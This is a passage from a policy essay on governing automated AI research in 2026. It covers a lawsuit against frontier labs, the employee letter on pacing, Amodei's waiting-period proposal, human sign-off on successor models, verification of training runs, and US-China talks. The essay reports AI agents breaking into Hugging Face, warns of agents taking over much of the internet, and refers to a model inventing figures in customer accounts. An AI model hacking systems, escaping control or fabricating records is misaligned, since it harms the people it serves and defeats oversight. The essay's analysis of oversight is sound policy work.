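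The state laws on frontier models add little to this. The RAISE Act even preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. This provision does not create a new defence, but "factor" is vague, and a developer might try to argue that it includes its own AI.

### The suit to stop frontier development

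On 12 November 2026 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want to block further development of the most advanced models before harm occurs, whereas liability normally follows harm. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

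If the suit succeeded, it would affect research more directly than any of the laws, because a court could stop work that no regulator has the power to stop. California's unfair competition law allows judges to forbid a practice, but private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property because of it. That is difficult when the harm they fear is in the future. California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the practice.

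The plaintiffs would then have to persuade a judge that developing frontier AI is itself unfair, and the judge would have to define what the companies must stop. Companies could easily avoid an order that was too narrow by renaming the work, while a broad one could halt useful research. Judges may well prefer to leave that decision to legislators.

The plaintiffs can reasonably cite executives' warnings, which bear on whether the companies knew of the danger. But doing so also gives the companies' lawyers another reason to advise them to publish less. That could leave the public less informed, because much of what it knows about automated research comes from companies that chose to publish it.

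## Proposals to slow automated research and to require human approval

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a way to slow automated research at all the leading companies at once, which none of these laws provides.

### What the employees asked for

The short letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" this work, which means deliberately slowing it without necessarily stopping it.

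The AI workers want the option of a pause later, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet, and they proposed no speed or date. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that a policy specialist who had talked to many of them said "they don't want a pause".

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. The Decoder pointed out that the signatories don't agree with one another. They asked for the option to slow down, which someone who thinks a slowdown is overdue and someone who doubts it will ever be necessary can both support.

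The signatories turned to the government because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a problem in game theory. Two companies may both prefer a slower race, but each gains by going faster, whatever the other does. A promise to slow down is therefore worth little unless each company can check that the other is keeping it.

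### Whether the letter's claims hold up

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the letter in August. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) identify three claims in the letter and note that the signatories did not specifically justify any of them.

The first is that companies are close to fully automating AI research. Fist and colleagues see some evidence for this. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months, and METR projects in a simple forecast that AI will be doing more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. But in August, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup in general capabilities. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which makes a speedup more credible, at least at that company. Fist and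 colleagues add that even full automation might only keep progress at its present rate.

The second claim is that automating the research would be dangerous because it could bring existing risks forward and reduce human oversight. Fist and colleagues worry most about fields in which attack is easier than defence. A company can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get the model, but nobody can protect a population against an engineered virus in the same way. They also discuss loss of control and the concentration of power. They find all of these risks plausible but hard to evaluate with the available evidence.

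The third claim, that an option to slow down would help, depends on what slowing down means. Fist and colleagues propose a narrow version with two parts:

1. The government and the companies specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them.
2. If a company crosses a threshold, it has incentives to move staff and computing to other work. That could be safety research, protecting society against new AI capabilities, or putting existing models to wider use.

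On this definition, pacing could still allow much faster progress than today's. It also addresses the fear that a slowdown would delay new medicines, since a company could use the same chips to run models for hospitals. But such applied work is hard to separate from AI research. Revenue from existing models pays for the next ones, and training a model to do chemistry may also improve its general reasoning.

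Fist and colleagues give another reason to prepare. If automated research causes a serious accident, politicians will have to act quickly, and they may adopt a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

### What the government could do first

Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations, chosen to be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be slow or harmless. The most important ones would give the government information, expertise and a way to check on companies.

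Bills already in Congress would require AI developers to disclose more information. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require them to explain how they review risks before using a model internally, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research. This requirement would apply to automated research much more directly than the state laws do.

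Fist and colleagues hope that employees will persuade their companies to publish how far they have automated their research, but would not compel companies to do so. This is probably the weakest part of their report, since METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that a company will often withhold the evidence outsiders find most useful.

Fist and colleagues would build expertise by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of whom would work inside the AI companies. CAISI would also draw up guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs and how a company should divide its resources between capabilities and safety. Nobody would have to commit to the guidelines in advance. Fist and colleagues mainly want officials and companies to plan for a sudden jump in capabilities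 before it happens.

Some other recommendations would speed up AI development, including more electricity, quicker approval of data centres and tighter limits on China's access to chips. A larger lead is meant to let American companies slow down without a rival overtaking them. But these measures would also give the companies more computing power to automate research, so the plan works only if they are willing to use the lead to slow down.

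### Conditions for a pause

Anthropic had written in June that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

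One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who is ahead. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." A promise to slow down is easy to make when it depends on a verification system nobody has built. But the condition is reasonable, because a company that paused, wrongly trusting its rivals to do the same, could lose its lead without slowing the field.

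Anthropic considers the problem harder than nuclear arms control, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and the inputs to training have many other uses. Anyone who continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. If research moves at 1.9 times its old pace, three months of cheating would produce almost as much progress as six months did before.

The comparison with silos is less convincing for the very largest runs. Fist and colleagues cite a projection that by 2030 a single run could need between 4 and 14 gigawatts, and a data centre of that size is hard to conceal. What the chips inside it are doing is much harder to see. The report describes several ways to find out:

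- **Power meters** outside the chips could help to tell training from the running of finished models, because the two draw electricity in different patterns.
- **Secure features in the chips** could confirm certain facts about the work without revealing its content.
- **Spot checks** would repeat a small sample of the declared computing to see whether the results match, much as a tax inspector checks some receipts.
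- **AI inspectors** would read confidential records, report only whether someone had broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped.

None of these is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and the industry to set up a consortium to build prototypes and, eventually, an entire data centre whose use outsiders can verify.

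Automated research might also be hard to identify with meters, because research agents, like agents answering customers, are finished models in use. Better training methods make cheating easier too. If they cut the computing needed for a given capability tenfold each year, which Fist and colleagues think possible, a run that fills a large data centre today would need a hundredth of that computing in two years. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limits to cover the same danger.

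### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group with greater abilities could take over much of the internet.

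Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. They can learn a great deal from today's models, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every frontier company have outside evaluators inside it, that companies in democracies agree, with government support, to limit the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

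Companies may need that support because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws had already urged companies to coordinate, in a statement hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called joint efforts to pace development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned some of this into an outline for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, explains that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

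1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly an employee's access would check whether safety practices work as described.
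4. **A speed limit.** A much more capable model could not help to build the next one until a waiting period had passed.
5. **Pacing.** Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power to block training would be new in law, but the government had already been restricting models. Nolan reports that in the two months before the open letter, the Trump administration had Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended for several weeks and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with few rules and little transparency. Amodei wants a defined process so that such decisions are not arbitrary or secret. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor.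 He still prefers the government's judgement to that of companies assessing the risks of their own products.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to be free to go further and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Under such a law, the customers with invented figures in their accounts could still sue.

### What a waiting period would change

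The speed limit is the principle aimed most directly at automated research. Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days, and each generation does the research for the next. A wait of 75 days would lengthen the cycle to 195 days. The company would then produce about 1.9 generations a year instead of 3.0, a drop of 38 per cent.

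That assumes research stops during the wait. In practice, the company would go on working with its previous model. If the older model does research at a fraction *r* of the new one's speed, the company loses only 75 × (1 − *r*) days:

| Speed of the older model compared with the new one | Length of a cycle | Generations a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research during the wait | 195 days | 1.9 | 38 per cent |
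| Half as fast | 158 days | 2.3 | 24 per cent |
| Nine-tenths as fast | 128 days | 2.9 | 6 per cent |

The rule would therefore slow a company most when its new model is much better than the old one, which is when a slowdown seems most useful. If progress is gradual, the wait would slow the company only slightly.

In Lifland's more detailed model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones.

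The two-month wait in the November plan is far shorter than the year or two Amodei had asked for in September, when he said that much time could greatly reduce the risk. The agency could lengthen the wait, and the fifth principle might add other delays.

A waiting period also does not ensure that anyone uses the time to test the model. The accounting company could have waited 75 days without asking its new model about missing records. It could also have sold the model in the meantime, because the rule restricts only its use in research. Customers might then have discovered the invented figures before the model helped to train its successor. This would have benefited the successor, but the customers would already have received the invented figures.

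Anthropic has begun a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. It has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lifland estimates that repeating the 14-day wait for every new model would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He expects the postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research will continue.

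Parekh also lists the transfer of more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of capabilities work, to alignment, security and safeguards. This may matter more than either delay, because it changes what people do with the time. Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

### A signature for every successor

A proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would put a human decision between one generation of models and the next. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, observe that governance in aviation, nuclear power and finance has always assumed that people can understand the work and keep up with it, and that someone can answer for it. They think recursive self-improvement undermines all three assumptions. They don't rely on a moratorium, because every leading developer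 would have to join and no such agreement is in sight.

Under their proposal, authority would rise through several levels:

- **Inside the company,** researchers sort planned work by risk before a project starts. Routine work goes ahead. Anything harder to reverse, such as changing how the company trains the next model, needs a written case and a person's approval.
- **Between generations,** nobody can create a successor model or put one into use without human sign-off.
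- **Outside the company,** an independent review panel can go to the government without going through the company's board. If a safeguard has frozen the work, only a person on the panel can let it resume.
- **Above the panel,** a new government body receives its reports.

The company's directors could not hold back the panel's warnings, because the panel could bypass the board. The panel would also be a forum in Bovens's sense, since it could refuse to restart the work. But the government body would not be entirely disinterested, because a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of China's has a reason to prefer approval.

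In the accounting case, the change to the practice problems would have needed a written justification instead of a one-line summary. But the company would probably have had an agent write it, and the person reading it would have had to know which questions to ask.

Approving whole models would avoid the volume of decisions that the engineer faced. At one generation every 120 days, someone would have to sign about three times a year, with weeks to prepare for each decision. But each signature would cover far more. An engineer who passes forty changes a day passes about 3,400 in the working days of one cycle, and she is one of many engineers. Whoever approves the successor would accept all of their changes at once, mostly on the basis of other people's summaries and tests.

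The approver would also face more pressure to approve than to refuse. A refusal delays the research immediately, and rivals and investors can see the delay. A mistaken approval may do no visible harm for months, and by then several other people will have shared in the decision. Over time, approval could easily become a formality, as permission requests seem to have become for many users of Claude Code.

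Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In a related criticism, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Ginns and colleagues partly meet this objection, since their panel could keep the work frozen. A panel could also publish in advance which findings would lead it to refuse, which would make it harder for executives to call a refusal arbitrary.

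### Who would gain from the rules

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that a leading company was trying to shape the rules in its own interest.

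Some on the left share this suspicion. Timothy Noah of the left-leaning New Republic wants regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A rule that slows everyone equally could help keep the leader ahead. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares.

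Parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic, though. Small companies would be exempt, so they would not bear the cost of audits. The waiting period would most hurt whichever company had made the largest advance, and in the second half of 2026 that was often Anthropic. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the essay appeared. Investors may have expected the rules to help the company, or expected no rules.

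Anthropic's self-interest is a good reason to have someone else draft the law, but it does not show that waiting periods or outside tests are bad ideas. People who have nothing to gain from Anthropic's success have proposed similar measures. Ginns and colleagues' panel would be much less comfortable for the company than evaluators it chose itself.

### Those who want a full stop

Other critics think Amodei's plan is much too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow to about 50, though he believed the only safe course was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the figure to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would reach the level that worries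 him, so even if each 14-day wait delayed research by its full length, the total delay would be 84 days.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits in the meantime. They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. A moderate slowdown could provide enough time if alignment needs an extra year or two of work, but waits of 75 days will not help much if it needs a decade.

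Support for stronger measures goes well beyond AI forecasters. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people had signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. In September 2026, heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2025 statement, responded by calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*). Civil society groups also asked governments for limits that month in the *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect, 2026).

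### Those who doubt the danger

Sceptics question whether there is anything to slow. Salvaggio treats the intelligence explosion as one of the promises behind the AI boom, and notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup appeared shortly before the company sold its shares. He expects self-improvement to stall for lack of good scores, and if it does, warnings about it mostly advertise the product. Parekh recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the September essay and that "Washington called it a hoax".

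If the sceptics are right, new models would be only slightly better at research than old ones, and a waiting period would do little harm. The table above suggests that a company would lose a few days per generation. Other measures carry greater risks. A government with the power to block training could misuse it, and a panel that held up a useful medical model for no good reason would hurt patients. Amodei himself mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Someone unsure how dangerous automated research is could therefore support the wait and the reporting rules now, and ask for better evidence before supporting the rest.

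### Where talks between the United States and China stand

If only America slows down, the slowdown can last only as long as its lead over China. Fist and colleagues put that lead at about eight months, and Lifland estimates that the proposed waiting period would use up about two of them. The extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September is longer than the lead, so it would require China to slow down too, or American measures to hold China back.

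The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

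None of this yet limits automated research. An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack, but neither country would learn from it how much research the other's agents were doing. On 1 December, the British politician Andy Burnham called for urgent international agreement, warning that recursive self-improvement could remove people from the loop (Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

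Before the September summit, Fist and colleagues proposed that the two governments start modestly by trying to agree on common guidelines for automated research, because companies from both countries had signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The governments could also begin to discuss which verification technologies each would accept, and whether inspectors should come from the other country or a third party.
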